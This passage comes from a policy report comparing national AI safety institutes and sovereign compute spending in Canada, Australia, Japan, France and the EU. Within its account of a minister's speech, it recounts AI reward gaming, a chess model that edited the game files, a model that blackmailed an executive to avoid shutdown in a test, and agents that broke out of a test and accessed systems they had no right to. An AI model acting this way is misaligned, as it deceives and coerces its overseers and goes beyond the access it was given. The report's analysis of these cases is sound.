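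A body's projects and tests are better evidence than its mandate, though, because it is easy to add a risk to a list. The mandates also differ a good deal. According to the Centre for Future Generations' *The AI Safety Institute Network*, governments agreed in Seoul in May 2024 to promote safe, secure and trustworthy AI, but each decides for itself what this means for its institute.

| Body | Founded | Legal basis | Budget | Staff | Access to models | Listed risks |
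|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canadian AI Safety Institute | November 2024 | No law of its own; part of the industry ministry | C$50 million over five years, plus C$50 million in 2026 | Small office; outside researchers do much of the work | Voluntary | Fake content, fraud, dangerous systems, systems that hinder human oversight |
| Australian AI Safety Institute | Announced November 2025, open by mid-2026 | No law of its own; part of the industry department | A$29.9 million over four years | Small team | Voluntary | Everyday harms; also autonomy, biological risks, mass persuasion, misalignment |
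| Japan AI Safety Institute | February 2024 | No law of its own; part of a government IT agency | Part of the agency's funding | A few dozen before a planned doubling | Voluntary | Toxic output, disinformation, bias, misuse, privacy, security |
| INESIA (France) | January 2025 | No law of its own; coordinates existing bodies | Mostly its members' own | Mostly its members' own | Voluntary | Threats to national security, unreliable models |
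| EU AI Office | Early 2024 | Commission decision; AI Act | About €46.5 million to start | More than 125 in 2025, for all its tasks | Legal right since August 2026 | Weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, loss of control |

### Canada's mandate and its projects

The Government of Canada's *Canada launches Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024) names three risks: disinformation campaigns, cybersecurity breaches and election interference. None of them requires better AI than already existed in 2024. Less than two weeks later, officials went further in Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Question Period Note* (2024), written to help the minister answer questions in Parliament. They warned that AI could make it easier to develop bioweapons, and that it was hard to align "increasingly capable systems" with objectives set by humans.

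The next year's version, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Question Period Note* (2025), still mentions bioweapons but leaves out the warning about alignment. It also reports a new $1 million partnership with the British institute to fund alignment research, which is a good reason not to read too much into the omission.

The Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute now lists among its concerns impersonation, fraud and other fake content, and systems that "may be dangerous or hinder human oversight". The last phrase mildly describes losing control of AI. It puts the institute closer than Canada's national strategy to the worries of Yoshua Bengio, who welcomed the institute's launch.

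Most of the Canadian AI Safety Institute's projects concern known harms. More than half of its first $50 million went to CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation that funds outside scientists on the institute's behalf. By late 2025 CIFAR had announced ten small grants and two longer projects, one on fake evidence in court and one on models that treat some dialects worse than others. The institute had also begun 13 projects with the National Research Council, including work on detecting deepfakes, safe robots and the risks of autonomous agents. When the institute opened, Tech Policy Press' *Initial Takeaways from the Canadian AI Safety Institute Launch* (2024) questioned whether it would put the most serious risks of next-generation systems first. Judging by these projects, it mostly didn't, although the work on agents and alignment would matter more as models improve.

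At the launch, an official told The Logic that Ottawa had not yet decided which risks to test for, or whether to ask for models before their release. Since then, access has come mostly in response to particular events. In February 2026 a gunman killed people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and it emerged that OpenAI had earlier banned him from ChatGPT without telling the police. Solomon said he would ask the institute to examine the company's model, according to CKOM, and in April he said the institute had gained access to all of OpenAI's "protocols" (Narcity's *AI safety institute looking at OpenAI protocols* (2026)). That word suggests the company's procedures for dealing with dangerous users. Inspecting these is useful, but an evaluator would learn little from them about what the next model can do.

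Canada got access to one of the most capable models that year through an intelligence agency rather than its safety institute. BetaKit's *Canadian government gains access to Anthropic's powerful Mythos model* reports that Anthropic gave the model to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, which belongs to that agency. This makes sense because the model is known for finding weaknesses in software. The Canadian government can therefore learn more about advanced AI than the institute's budget and access suggest.

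The expansion in the 2026 strategy will also pay for research and "transparent evaluations" of models. The Government of Canada did not say over how many years it will spend the money. When a journalist asked Solomon in September whether AI poses an existential risk, he said "we take all the risks seriously" and pointed to the institute's $50 million, according to CityNews' *As the debate over AI's safety rages on around the world* (2026).

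On the same day, Canada and Germany announced up to $300 million for Bengio's LawZero, to fund researchers, computing power and an office in Berlin (BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*). The maximum is three times the institute's two rounds of funding combined, though Germany will pay part of it. The Canadian government seems more willing to fund an attempt to build safe AI than to fund tests of AI built by others. Given LawZero's purpose, the grant is also better evidence that ministers worry about losing control of AI agents than anything in the institute's mandate.

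### Charlton's two horizons

Australia supported cooperation on AI safety science at the Seoul summit in May 2024, and campaigners took this as a commitment to set up an institute. Australia helped to found the international network of institutes that November but did not yet have one of its own. Ministers announced one a year later. Around the beginning of June 2026, Charlton said in *Speech to AFR AI Summit* that it was operational "as of today". Dudley-Nicholson and Garbutt-Young report in *'Deceiving' AI tech to be expanded in Australia* that Ed Husic, the minister who had proposed the guardrails, complained that the government had let 12 months "waltz right on past us".

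On 7 July 2026, Andrew Charlton, the assistant minister for science and technology, explained what the institute was for. In *AI Safety Forum*, he said the defining question of AI safety was "whether humans remain in control of what AI does". He divided the government's work into two "horizons". The first, the near term, covers apps that are unsafe for children, faulty medical devices, surveillance of workers, and unfair automated decisions about welfare. Under the second, the frontier, he listed AI systems that act with less human oversight, the spread of dangerous biological knowledge, chatbots that sway millions of people at once, and "above all, misalignment", which means AI pursuing goals that its makers did not intend.

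He gave three examples of misalignment:

- In 2016 OpenAI researchers rewarded an AI with points in a boat-racing game. It found that it could score more by circling a lagoon and hitting the same targets than by finishing the race.
- In 2025 researchers told leading models to beat a strong chess engine. One model that was losing edited the files that stored the positions of the pieces, and did this in dozens of games.
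- Also in 2025, an AI company tested a model that managed a fictional firm's email. The model learned that an executive was about to shut it down and that he was having an affair. It chose blackmail in 96 per cent of trials.

The boat was a simple program that exploited a badly chosen reward. More worryingly, the chess and email models worked out plans that nobody had suggested. But the researchers had designed the email test to give the model a motive and a threat to use, so the 96 per cent does not estimate how often AI would blackmail a real manager. Charlton acknowledged that the scenario was "deliberately engineered" and that nobody had seen such blackmail outside a test.

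He wanted the government to address such behaviour while it was "still confined to the testing lab". Less than a week after the speech, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and attacked the AI company Hugging Face, according to OpenAI's report.

Charlton also argued for acting before the evidence is complete, because by the time it is undeniable, it may be too late. This is close to the opposite of Joelle Pineau's advice to Canada's task force to stick to measurable risks. Charlton did not mention AGI or give a date, so he did not forecast human-level AI. But he expected much more than a productivity tool: systems that might draft legislation or run the power grid while pursuing slightly wrong goals. None of the speeches by leaders of the five governments described the problem of control in this much detail.

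The institute's first two research projects belong to the second horizon. In one, it is working with the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, to study what happens when many AI agents interact. Charlton compared this to traffic, which can jam even if every driver obeys the rules. The researchers are studying how one agent's errors, lies or malicious instructions could spread through a network of others, and are writing a framework to help people recognise the danger. The other project, led by the national science agency CSIRO, examines how people can check the work of AI that is too capable or too fast for them to supervise step by step.

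Charlton compared AI to aircraft, which cannot fly without a certificate of airworthiness, but in July Australian policy gave neither the institute nor anyone else the power to stop a company from releasing a model. On 10 November 2026, ministers proposed to change this. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) describes a planned law that would require frontier companies to manage serious risks, secure their models, allow independent evaluation and quickly report incidents. A new regulator would enforce these duties with "significant penalties", and the institute would provide the technical expertise.

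The plan restores part of the guardrails that Australian ministers had dropped eleven months earlier, but only for the most advanced models. It still has no start date or threshold, and ministers have not published a bill. The immediate reason for the plan was that an OpenAI agent got into a government health website, including a portal for Medicare statistics. iTnews' *Gov proposes AI safety regulator* also links the plan to the incident. Ministers had known the argument for testing frontier models since at least 2024 but acted on it only after the incident.

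### Japan's checklists and France's coordination

Japan opened its institute in February 2024, before the other three countries. Its best-known work is a pair of guides for companies, both from September 2024. One covers red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. The other, the *Guide to Evaluation Perspectives on AI Safety*, lists ten things to check:

1. toxic output
2. disinformation and manipulation
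3. fairness
4. high-risk or unintended uses
5. privacy
6. security
7. whether people can explain the results
8. robustness
9. data quality
10. whether others can verify the system

A company could use this list to test a customer-service chatbot. The list would be less useful for a system that might deceive its testers, because it has no separate item for loss of control. The guide is evidence of what Japanese officials thought companies needed in 2024, and it is consistent with the aim of getting cautious firms to adopt AI. The plan to double the institute's staff suggests that ministers later wanted more than checklists, though they may still have had ordinary products in mind.

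France created INESIA, its national institute for AI evaluation and security, ten days before the Paris summit. It coordinates existing bodies: the cybersecurity agency ANSSI, the computing research institute Inria, the national testing laboratory LNE, and PEReN, a government team that studies digital platforms. The prime minister's defence and security secretariat and the economy ministry steer it.

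INESIA relies on its members for most of its money and staff. This made it cheap and quick to set up and gave it experienced people, including those at LNE, which was testing AI before ChatGPT existed. It also makes INESIA's own budget almost useless as evidence of whether the French government expects AGI. The defence secretariat's role is more informative because it shows that the government regards advanced AI partly as a security matter, but security officials would want to examine foreign models whether or not they expected AGI.

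### The AI Office's right to test

The EU AI Office is the only one of the five that can make a company open up its model. The AI Act gives the power to the European Commission, and the office does the work. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to proceed in stages:

1. It asks the company for documents and information.
2. If these are not enough to show whether the company complies, or if it suspects a systemic risk, it evaluates the model. It can demand access through the company's software interface or to the source code, and appoint outside experts.
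3. It can require the company to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
4. It can fine the company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

To prepare to use these powers, the Commission invited bids in 2025 for about €9 million of technical help with testing, including one contract specifically for loss of control. Of the five governments, the EU therefore has the clearest sequence from a named risk to a test to a penalty. But models already on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The powers also mainly concern models that companies offer in Europe, so a developer that keeps its strongest model for its own researchers may not be covered.

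### A network without "safety" in its name

All five bodies belong to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which ten members launched in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. Its mission statement (2024) sets out four tasks: research on risks and capabilities, common ways of testing, shared guidance, and helping more countries take part.

A year later the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator. According to the UK Government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, they changed the name because the science of measuring AI has to keep pace with the technology. *Global AI safety network latest to drop 'safety' from name* (Hersey and Yoo, 2025) describes the change as part of a pattern, since Britain had already renamed its AI Safety Institute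 the AI Security Institute and the American one had become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

The network's new name probably made it easier for the Trump administration, which disliked talk of AI safety, to stay in. It is poor evidence that the other members had come to expect less of AI, because accurate measurement is more urgent if models improve quickly. Canada, Australia and Japan also kept "safety" in the names of their own institutes. But the change narrows the network's purpose. Somebody still has to decide how good at writing malicious code a model can be before it is unacceptable, and people can measure that ability without agreeing on a limit.

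The members' later work fits the new name. In Seoul in July 2026 they completed their first guidance for outside evaluators, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The guidance covers how to choose a test, make results comparable, and get a model to perform as well as it can. The last of these matters a great deal for safety, because a tester who gives up too early will report that a dangerous ability is missing. The Canadian institute added advice on what to publish. It favours openness about methods but recommends withholding details that could help somebody build a weapon or defeat a model's safeguards.

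### Three joint tests

The American, British and Singaporean institutes led the network's first joint test in November 2024. They tested one model, Meta's Llama 3.1, which anyone could download. The test covered academic knowledge, performance in several languages, and how often the model made things up about a text it was given. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* describes the exercise as a proof of concept. Its main purpose was to find out how institutes in different countries could test the same model and compare their results.

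Japan helped lead the second test, published in February 2025, in which the institutes checked whether models follow safety rules in different languages (Australian Government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025)). They translated more than 6,000 prompts across ten languages, including French and Telugu, and gave them to two downloadable models. The prompts asked for help with crimes, private information or copyrighted text, or tried to trick the model into ignoring its rules. The strength of the safeguards varied by language and by type of harm. A separate AI model used to judge the answers was not always reliable, so people had to check its judgments.

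This finding has practical importance for countries like Canada and Japan, whose citizens may get weaker protection than English speakers do. Small institutes can also add language expertise that a laboratory in California may lack, such as someone who can judge an answer in Farsi.

The third test, in July 2025, was of AI agents. One group of institutes tested whether agents leak sensitive information or help with fraud, and another tested their hacking ability. The AI Office was one of three members that ran the hacking tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). The UK AI Security Institute's *International joint testing exercise* gives the aim as aligning the participants' methods. The participants were therefore less interested in ranking the models than in how their own choices, such as the number of attempts they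 allow an agent, changed the scores.

The tests moved in eight months from school-style knowledge to agents' ability to hack, which suggests the institutes were following the technology closely. None of the three tests directly measured the ability to deceive testers or escape control, although Canada, Australia and the EU all list some form of that risk. The institutes may be testing for this privately or with the British institute, but the network's public work has mostly taught it how to test.

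### Whether small budgets mean low expectations

For comparison, Mint's *AI oversight* puts the British institute's budget at about £66 million a year and the American institute's at $10 million. *Australia's government has woken up to the risks of AI* (Weatherall, 2026) gives figures for the others, including A$29.4 million over four years for Australia, slightly less than the A$29.9 million ministers announced. The yearly budgets in Australian dollars are roughly as follows.

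| Institute | A$ million a year |
|---|---|
| Britain | 125 |
| United States | 15 |
| Singapore | 11 |
| Canada, before the 2026 expansion | 10 |
| Australia | 7 |

If a researcher costs A$250,000 a year with overheads, the Australian institute's yearly budget would pay for about 30 people, with nothing left for computing power. Those people are supposed to test frontier models, advise every regulator, study agents and alignment, and represent Australia abroad. OpenAI spent US$19 billion on research and development in 2025, which means it spent the equivalent of the institute's yearly budget every two hours or slightly more.

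Such low spending might suggest that ministers don't expect much from AI, since a government that expected AGI by 2030 would presumably spend more to find out what the models can do. In *Supercharging our AI Safety Institute now could make all the difference*, Chaney (2026), an independent member of Australia's parliament, asked for A$100 million a year for the institute. She also argued that funding brings access to models, citing Britain's well-funded institute, which was able to test Anthropic's Mythos early.

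The American figure is a problem for this conclusion. The United States has most of the leading developers, and its president talks about superintelligence, yet it spends only about twice as much on its institute as Australia does. Budgets also depend on what ministers think a government should do and what finance ministries will approve. The Canadian institute got another $2 million for cyber defence research in December 2026, days after an AI-enabled attack on federal systems (Global News' *AI minister says Canada urgently needs global safety board* (2026)). That increase was a response to the attack more than a reflection of anyone's view of AGI.

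Supporters of small institutes can also reply that countries can easily share testing. If British scientists find that a model can help somebody make a pathogen, the finding also applies in Australia, which gains little by repeating the work. Australia signed agreements with Britain and Canada in May 2026 to share testing methods and information about risks. The British Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) adds coordinated evaluations and possible exchanges of staff. This sharing lets a small institute concentrate on local languages, local regulators and a few research questions. INESIA similarly advises evaluators with few resources to start from the decision that a test should inform, run something quick, and go deeper only if it finds a signal.

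This is a good argument for not building five copies of the British institute, but it holds only if that institute can get access to the models and share what it learns. The institute tests models under voluntary agreements. In September 2026 it said that nobody outside the United States had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. Reports that month said the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until it had reviewed them. By October Britain was again testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* in The Indian Express. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

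Narcity's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* reports that Solomon, Canada's AI minister, wants a "technology stability board" to test whether models are aligned before they are released. In November 2026 Canada and France also signed a Paris declaration on AI safety and security with several other governments and with developers including Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and Cohere (Nichols, 2026, *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*). In December Solomon still would not confirm that the board would be created. Until the board exists or Australia passes its law, the EU's AI Office is the only one of the five bodies with a legal right to see a model, and EU confidentiality rules limit what it can tell the others.

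## Why Canada, France and Japan are paying for their own computing power

The Canadian government has set aside more than twenty times as much money for computing power as for its AI Safety Institute. France and Japan are also adding computing power, France mostly with investors' money and Japan with large sums of public money. All three want *sovereign compute*, computing capacity located in a country and subject to its law. The purpose of the spending matters as well as the amount, because a government that pays to train frontier models presumably expects more from AI than one that buys servers for local firms.

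### Four reasons to want computers at home

Ministers give four main reasons for the spending and usually combine several of them.

| Reason | Typical purchase | What it suggests about AI |
|---|---|---|
| Control under national law | Data centres that domestic companies own and run | AI is important enough that losing access would hurt |
| Access for researchers and small firms | Public supercomputers, subsidised computing time | People in the country already have good uses for it |
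| Industrial policy | Chip factories, stakes in companies, cheap electricity | Demand for computing will grow |
| A place at the frontier | Very large sites, money for model developers | The best models will be worth much more than the next best |

Only the last reason has much to do with human-level AI, and even a government with modest expectations of AI might want a national company that builds good models.

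A country can have more or less control over the computing power it uses. *AI Compute Sovereignty* (Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, 2025) distinguishes three questions: where the machines are, who owns the company that runs them, and who makes the chips. In December 2024 the Canadian government awarded the Toronto developer Cohere $240 million for computing at a new data centre in Cambridge, Ontario. Hemmadi (2025) reports in *Budget reveals how Ottawa plans to make data-centre deals* that the American company CoreWeave built the centre. The machines are in Canada, but the CLOUD Act, a 2018 US law, lets US authorities demand data that American companies hold abroad.

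Domestic data centres also don't guarantee access to the best models. When the US government ordered Anthropic to block foreigners from its two strongest models in June 2026, a Canadian data centre could have kept running any model its customers had a copy of, but not Anthropic's.

### Canada's supercomputer and access fund

Canada launched its compute strategy in December 2024 with up to $2 billion. The Government of Canada's *Canada to drive billions in investments to build domestic AI compute capacity* (2024) divides this into up to $700 million for commercial data centres, $1 billion for public machines and $300 million to help smaller companies buy computing time. The government's official page, *Canadian Sovereign AI Compute Strategy*, gives the first three reasons in the table above. On it, the government promises affordable access, protection for Canadian data and more "AI champions",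 and doesn't mention AGI.

The largest public project is a supercomputer. The Government of Canada's *Canada launches national initiative to build large-scale AI supercomputing capacity* (2026), which invited applications to build it, lists its uses as health care, energy, manufacturing and scientific discovery. The programme's budget has risen from up to $705 million (Mondaq) to $890 million. The government plans to choose an operator early in 2027, according to BetaKit's *Canada to join European supercomputer program, collaborate on tech priorities*. In its national AI strategy, the government promises the machine by 2031. Some developers expect AGI before then, and a minister who believed them would probably have wanted the supercomputer sooner.

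In the meantime, Canada has joined EuroHPC, the body behind the EU's gigafactories, so Canadian researchers can apply to use JUPITER in Germany. Solomon called this "a compute power no one can build alone".

The Compute Access Fund has moved faster. Solomon expected a couple of hundred requests and received 1,500, so the government raised the fund from $300 million to $1 billion. By November 2026 it had committed $118 million to 89 companies, according to BetaKit's *Feds will now pay 80 percent of costs under AI Compute Access*. The fund now pays up to 80 per cent of a company's computing costs if the company uses a Canadian-owned provider, and up to 50 per cent otherwise.

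The fund is far too small to train frontier models. Its largest eligible projects cost $5 million. If renting an H100, the Nvidia chip used as a yardstick for the gigafactories, costs about $4 an hour, that would buy 1.25 million hours. At 40 per cent efficiency, the chips would do

1,250,000 × 3,600 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 1.8 × 10²⁴ operations,

or about a tenth of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. A company could use that to adapt an existing model to medical scans, which is the kind of project the fund supports.

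### Canada's 5.5 gigawatts

The Government of Canada expects much more from private data centres. It wrote in its 2026 strategy that commercial users would need 5.5 gigawatts (GW) of AI computing by 2030, while noting that estimates vary. (The industry measures data centres by the electricity they can draw.) Canada had about 300 megawatts (MW) in 2026, according to a Boston Consulting Group report cited in BetaKit's *Canadian tech sees promise in federal government’s 500-MW sovereign AI compute pledge* (2026). Capacity would have to grow about eighteenfold in four years, or slightly more than double every year. Data centres drawing 5.5 GW continuously would use about 48 terawatt-hours a year, roughly 8 per cent of the electricity Canada generates.

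This implies much faster change than the government's forecast that AI will raise productivity by 0.3 to 1.1 per cent a year. The two can be compatible, because the government expects the largest cloud companies to supply much of the 5.5 GW and to use it to serve foreign as well as Canadian customers. Canadians could also use today's models far more even if those models never match people at most work. The figure is therefore good evidence that officials expect demand for AI to rise sharply, but little evidence of how capable they think it will become.

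The sovereign part is smaller. Companies have proposed 850 MW by 2030, with room to grow to 2.3 GW, at sites that can each reach at least 100 MW. When the government announced a project with the telecoms company TELUS in May 2026, it was still working through non-binding memoranda and had committed no funding, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Government of Canada and TELUS advance work to build sovereign AI infrastructure* (2026).

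Ministers have repeatedly changed their minds about how much risk to take. In December 2024 Justin Trudeau's government promised $15 billion in loans and equity for data centres backed by pension funds, but the scheme never started. Mark Carney's first budget, in November 2025, did not revive it. According to Hemmadi, Solomon had "dozens and dozens" of proposals to consider but said that demand might not rise smoothly and that the government had to be as careful as other investors "if the music stops for a while".

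A year later, the government promised Canadian AI companies access to 500 MW. It plans to commit to buying computing time, which it can resell (offtake agreements), and to guarantee some of the financing (backstops). Gowling WLG's *Investing In Intelligence* (2026) notes that the government has yet to say which projects will qualify, so the 500 MW may overlap with the 850 MW. In BetaKit's *Q&A*, Solomon said the purpose was to stop the biggest cloud companies from taking all the capacity. His concern is access for smaller firms, which would be a problem however capable AI becomes.

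The frontier argument appears mainly in the government's decision to buy a stake in Cohere for up to $1.6 billion. *Canada announces landmark investment in Cohere to scale secure, sovereign AI* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026) describes this as a commercial investment alongside Nvidia, the telecoms company Bell and the German retailer Schwarz Group. Solomon's reasons were to keep the company Canadian, give the public a share of any profits and gain "a seat at the table". According to Global News' *Ottawa to invest up to $1.6B in Canadian AI firm Cohere*, the government also said the money would let Cohere develop "far more advanced models", but did not say how advanced. Solomon won't publish the commercial terms, so outsiders can't check how much growth the deal assumes.

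### France and other people's money

Macron announced €109 billion of planned AI investment on the eve of the Paris summit in February 2025. He called it the French equivalent of Stargate, a plan by OpenAI and its partners to spend up to $500 billion in the United States. The two plans are comparable per head of population, but the number of chips needed to train a model doesn't depend on a country's population, so a small country's proportionate share isn't enough to train the same model.

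The United Arab Emirates promised the most, €30–50 billion for a campus of about one gigawatt. Brookfield, a Canadian investment firm, promised €20 billion, and the cloud company Fluidstack €10 billion. The French government mainly offered sites, faster permits and nuclear electricity. France exported a record 89 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, enough to run about 10 GW of data centres all year, so the industrial case for attracting them is strong. The sovereignty case is weaker, because if Emirati investors own a campus full of American chips, France controls the land and the power supply and can apply its own law there, but depends on foreigners for the rest.

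The best-known project is a planned 1.4 GW campus near Paris. In May 2025 the Emirati fund MGX, the French state investment bank Bpifrance, Mistral and Nvidia said construction would begin in the second half of 2026 and the site would open in 2028.

The public machines are much smaller. The state spent about €40 million to add 1,456 H100s to Jean Zay, a supercomputer for researchers near Paris. A larger supercomputer, Alice Recoque, will cost about €550 million, with the EU paying roughly half. Scientists will use it for climate and materials research as well as AI.

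Mistral is the French government's main hope for developing frontier AI models. Bpifrance owns a small stake, but private investors have supplied most of the company's money, including €1.3 billion from the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML in September 2025. Mistral was one of the few European developers with its own large language models. In June 2025 it announced a computing service with 18,000 of Nvidia's latest chips at a site south of Paris. The chips would be equivalent to about 45,000 H100s and could do about 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations in 100 days, a third of the estimated number used to train Grok 4, which came out in July 2025.

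The announced French plans would not supply enough computing capacity to meet Macron's June 2026 goal of catching up within a year, although Mistral can rent computing elsewhere and good methods can make up for some of the missing chips. His deadline seems to be more an ambition than the basis for the spending.

### Japan's chips and models

Japan has committed by far the most public money. In November 2024 the government adopted a framework of more than ¥10 trillion (about €60 billion at the time) for AI and semiconductors up to fiscal 2030. Around ¥6 trillion is for subsidies and research contracts, and the rest is for equity and loan guarantees. Officials hoped the framework would bring total public and private investment to ¥50 trillion over ten years.

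Most of Japan's spending is chip policy. Japanese companies made about half of the world's chips in the late 1980s and about a tenth by 2019. The government's boldest attempt to reverse this decline is its support for Rapidus, which eight large companies founded in 2022 to make some of the world's most advanced chips in Hokkaido. Rapidus plans to start mass production in 2027. The founders put in only ¥7.3 billion, while the government planned in late 2025 to raise its total support to about ¥2.9 trillion by fiscal 2027. Ministers worry about relying on factories in Taiwan, which China claims, and cars, phones and weapons need chips too. The funding for Rapidus is therefore weak evidence of what ministers think about AGI.

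GENIAC, which the industry ministry started in 2024, supports AI more directly by paying part of the computing bill for Japanese teams that train their own models. It supported 10 teams in its first round, 20 in its second and 24 in its third. One of the largest early models was PLaMo-100B, a 100-billion-parameter model that a subsidiary of Preferred Networks trained on 2 trillion words and word fragments. Training took about 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations, assuming six operations per parameter for each word or fragment. This is 6 per cent of the estimate for GPT-4. The developers mainly wanted a model that was good at Japanese, which they could achieve without leading the world.

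Japanese newspapers reported a more ambitious plan in December 2025. The government would provide about ¥1 trillion over five years for a new company, involving SoftBank and Preferred Networks, to build a model with around a trillion parameters. By the rule of thumb applied to the gigafactories, training it would take about 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, a quarter of the estimate for Grok 4. Officials want the model partly to control robots, a field in which they think Japanese manufacturers have an advantage.

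Japan is also replacing Fugaku, the world's fastest supercomputer from 2020 to 2022. The research institute RIKEN is designing its successor, FugakuNEXT, with Fujitsu and Nvidia, and expects it to start around 2030. If it meets RIKEN's preliminary targets, it would have the AI computing power of about 150,000 H100 chips, one and a half times that of a large gigafactory at full size. A developer with the whole machine for 100 days could train a model on the scale of Grok 4. But RIKEN wants to combine AI with simulations of weather, materials and drugs, and scientists who need the machine for that work will not give it up for that long.

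### Public money and private pledges

Announcements often combine public money with planned private spending, so the table lists them separately. The public sums are what governments have promised, which is more than they have paid.

| Project | Public money | Private money | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada: Compute Access Fund | $1 billion | Companies pay at least 20% of their costs | $118 million committed |
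| Canada: public supercomputer | $890 million | None announced | No operator chosen |
| Canada: Cohere | Up to $1.6 billion in equity, plus $240 million for computing | Nvidia, Bell and Schwarz Group also investing | Government will pay its equity in stages |
| Canada: Bell in Saskatchewan | None for the first 300 MW | Over $50 billion for 1.2 GW | First part under construction; the rest non-binding |
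| France: February 2025 pledges | Mostly sites, permits and grid access | €109 billion, including foreign state funds | Largest campus due in 2028 |
| France: Alice Recoque | About €550 million, half from the EU | None | Contract signed in 2025 |
| Japan: AI and chip framework | Over ¥10 trillion to fiscal 2030 | Most of a hoped-for ¥50 trillion total | Running, with money approved year by year |
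| Japan: Rapidus, within the framework | About ¥2.9 trillion planned | Much smaller so far | Mass production due in 2027 |
| Japan: FugakuNEXT | About ¥110 billion | None announced | In design, due around 2030 |

Bell's project shows how uncertain some private investment figures are. The company is spending $1.7 billion on the first 300 MW near Regina, where its main tenants will be the American companies CoreWeave and Cerebras, according to Western Standard's *Bell Canada announces massive AI data centre near Regina*. The site will have 80 permanent jobs. The other 900 MW depends on a non-binding memorandum, according to BetaKit's *Bell announces $50 billion buildout to produce Canada’s largest data centre*. That part still needs customers, power and approvals (Friesen, 2026, *Bell's Saskatchewan AI expansion rests on a memorandum*).

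### How much 850 megawatts would buy

Epoch AI's September 2026 ranking put the largest AI data centre in operation, xAI's Colossus 2, at about 946 MW. The American company already had more capacity at that site than all the proposed Canadian sites combined would have by 2030.

At the same ratio of chips to power as Colossus 2, the Canadian sites' combined 850 MW would support the equivalent of about a million H100s. If one developer had all of them and could link the sites efficiently, it could do as many operations in about two weeks as Grok 4's training required. But the government wants the sites to serve "a broad spectrum of Canadian clients", and training one model across cities is hard because the chips must constantly exchange results. A single 100 MW site would have about as much computing power as one large gigafactory at full size.

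The public budgets buy much less. Bell's plan now comes to $52.5 billion for 1.2 GW, or about $44 million per megawatt. At that price, Canada's supercomputer budget would pay for about 20 MW, roughly the equivalent of JUPITER. In return for the government's investment, Cohere promised to spend at least $1.7 billion on computing by 2030. That would buy about 39 MW, or 4 per cent of Colossus 2. These figures support critics who think the spending is too small to matter at the frontier. Even Sean Mullin, who helped to design Canada's compute strategy and considers 500 MW a reasonable target, told BetaKit that 500 MW might be only a small share of demand by 2028 or 2029.

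### If AI stopped improving

One way to test whether a project depends on high expectations is to imagine that no model after 2026 is better than today's best.

| Project | Would it still make sense? |
|---|---|
| Access Fund and GENIAC | Yes, because firms could adapt today's models for years |
| Public supercomputers | Yes, because scientists need them for other work too |
| Canada's 850 MW | Probably, if firms keep finding uses for AI |
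| The 1.4 GW French campus and Bell's extra 900 MW | Only if demand grows a great deal without better models |
| Rapidus | Partly, since Japan would still want its own chip supply |
| Stakes in Cohere and Mistral | Unclear: they could catch up, but so could free models |
| Japan's trillion-parameter model | Yes, perhaps more than now |

None of these projects needs AGI to be worthwhile. The largest private campuses need demand to grow. Better models would help, but lower prices and gradual adoption by ordinary firms could also increase demand.

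Catching up with the frontier might even make more sense if progress stopped, because Cohere, Mistral and the Japanese company would then have a fixed level to reach. A government that expected an American laboratory to build AGI by 2028 would have less reason to fund a developer several years behind, unless it wanted a fallback in case the Americans cut off its access. It would probably also want a very large computing site before 2030 and the right to take over computing capacity in an emergency. The three governments' main public machines are due around 2030 or later, except for Alice Recoque, which is too small to meet that need.

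Other critics think the AI boom is a bubble. The Bank of England warned in October 2025 that the share prices of AI companies looked stretched and that the risk of a sharp fall had grown. Jason Furman, an economist at Harvard, estimated that spending on equipment and software for data centres accounted for 92 per cent of American economic growth in the first half of that year. If investors lose confidence, governments that waited could buy chips and half-finished buildings cheaply.

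The shortage of computing in late 2026 counts against this view for now. Ali Asaria, who runs the Canadian start-up Transformer Lab, told BetaKit that "almost nobody has capacity available at any price". But shortages are common shortly before a bubble bursts, and chips lose value within a few years, unlike the railways and fibre cables that earlier bubbles left behind. At Bell's price, 500 MW would cost about $22 billion, and under Canada's new guarantees taxpayers would have to cover part of any losses if the customers disappeared.

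## AI in defence papers, 2023 to 2026

In April 2026, Australian defence officials ranked AI above every other technology for its potential to cause disruption. Their 2024 strategy did not mention AI in its section on technological disruption.

The computing projects in Canada, France and Japan would mostly make sense even if AI stopped improving, so they are weak evidence of what officials expect. Defence papers can be better evidence, because warships and aircraft serve for decades and the people who choose them have to make assumptions about the technology of 2040.

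Officials tend to describe military AI either as a set of functions, such as finding targets, moving supplies, sorting intelligence and steering drones, or as a technology they expect to change which countries are powerful. In 2025 Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang presented an extreme version of the second view, arguing that states might sabotage a rival's AI project to stop the rival from gaining an unbeatable lead. An official can also expect AI to shift power without expecting AGI, since other technologies, such as nuclear weapons, have done so.

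### Australia's three papers

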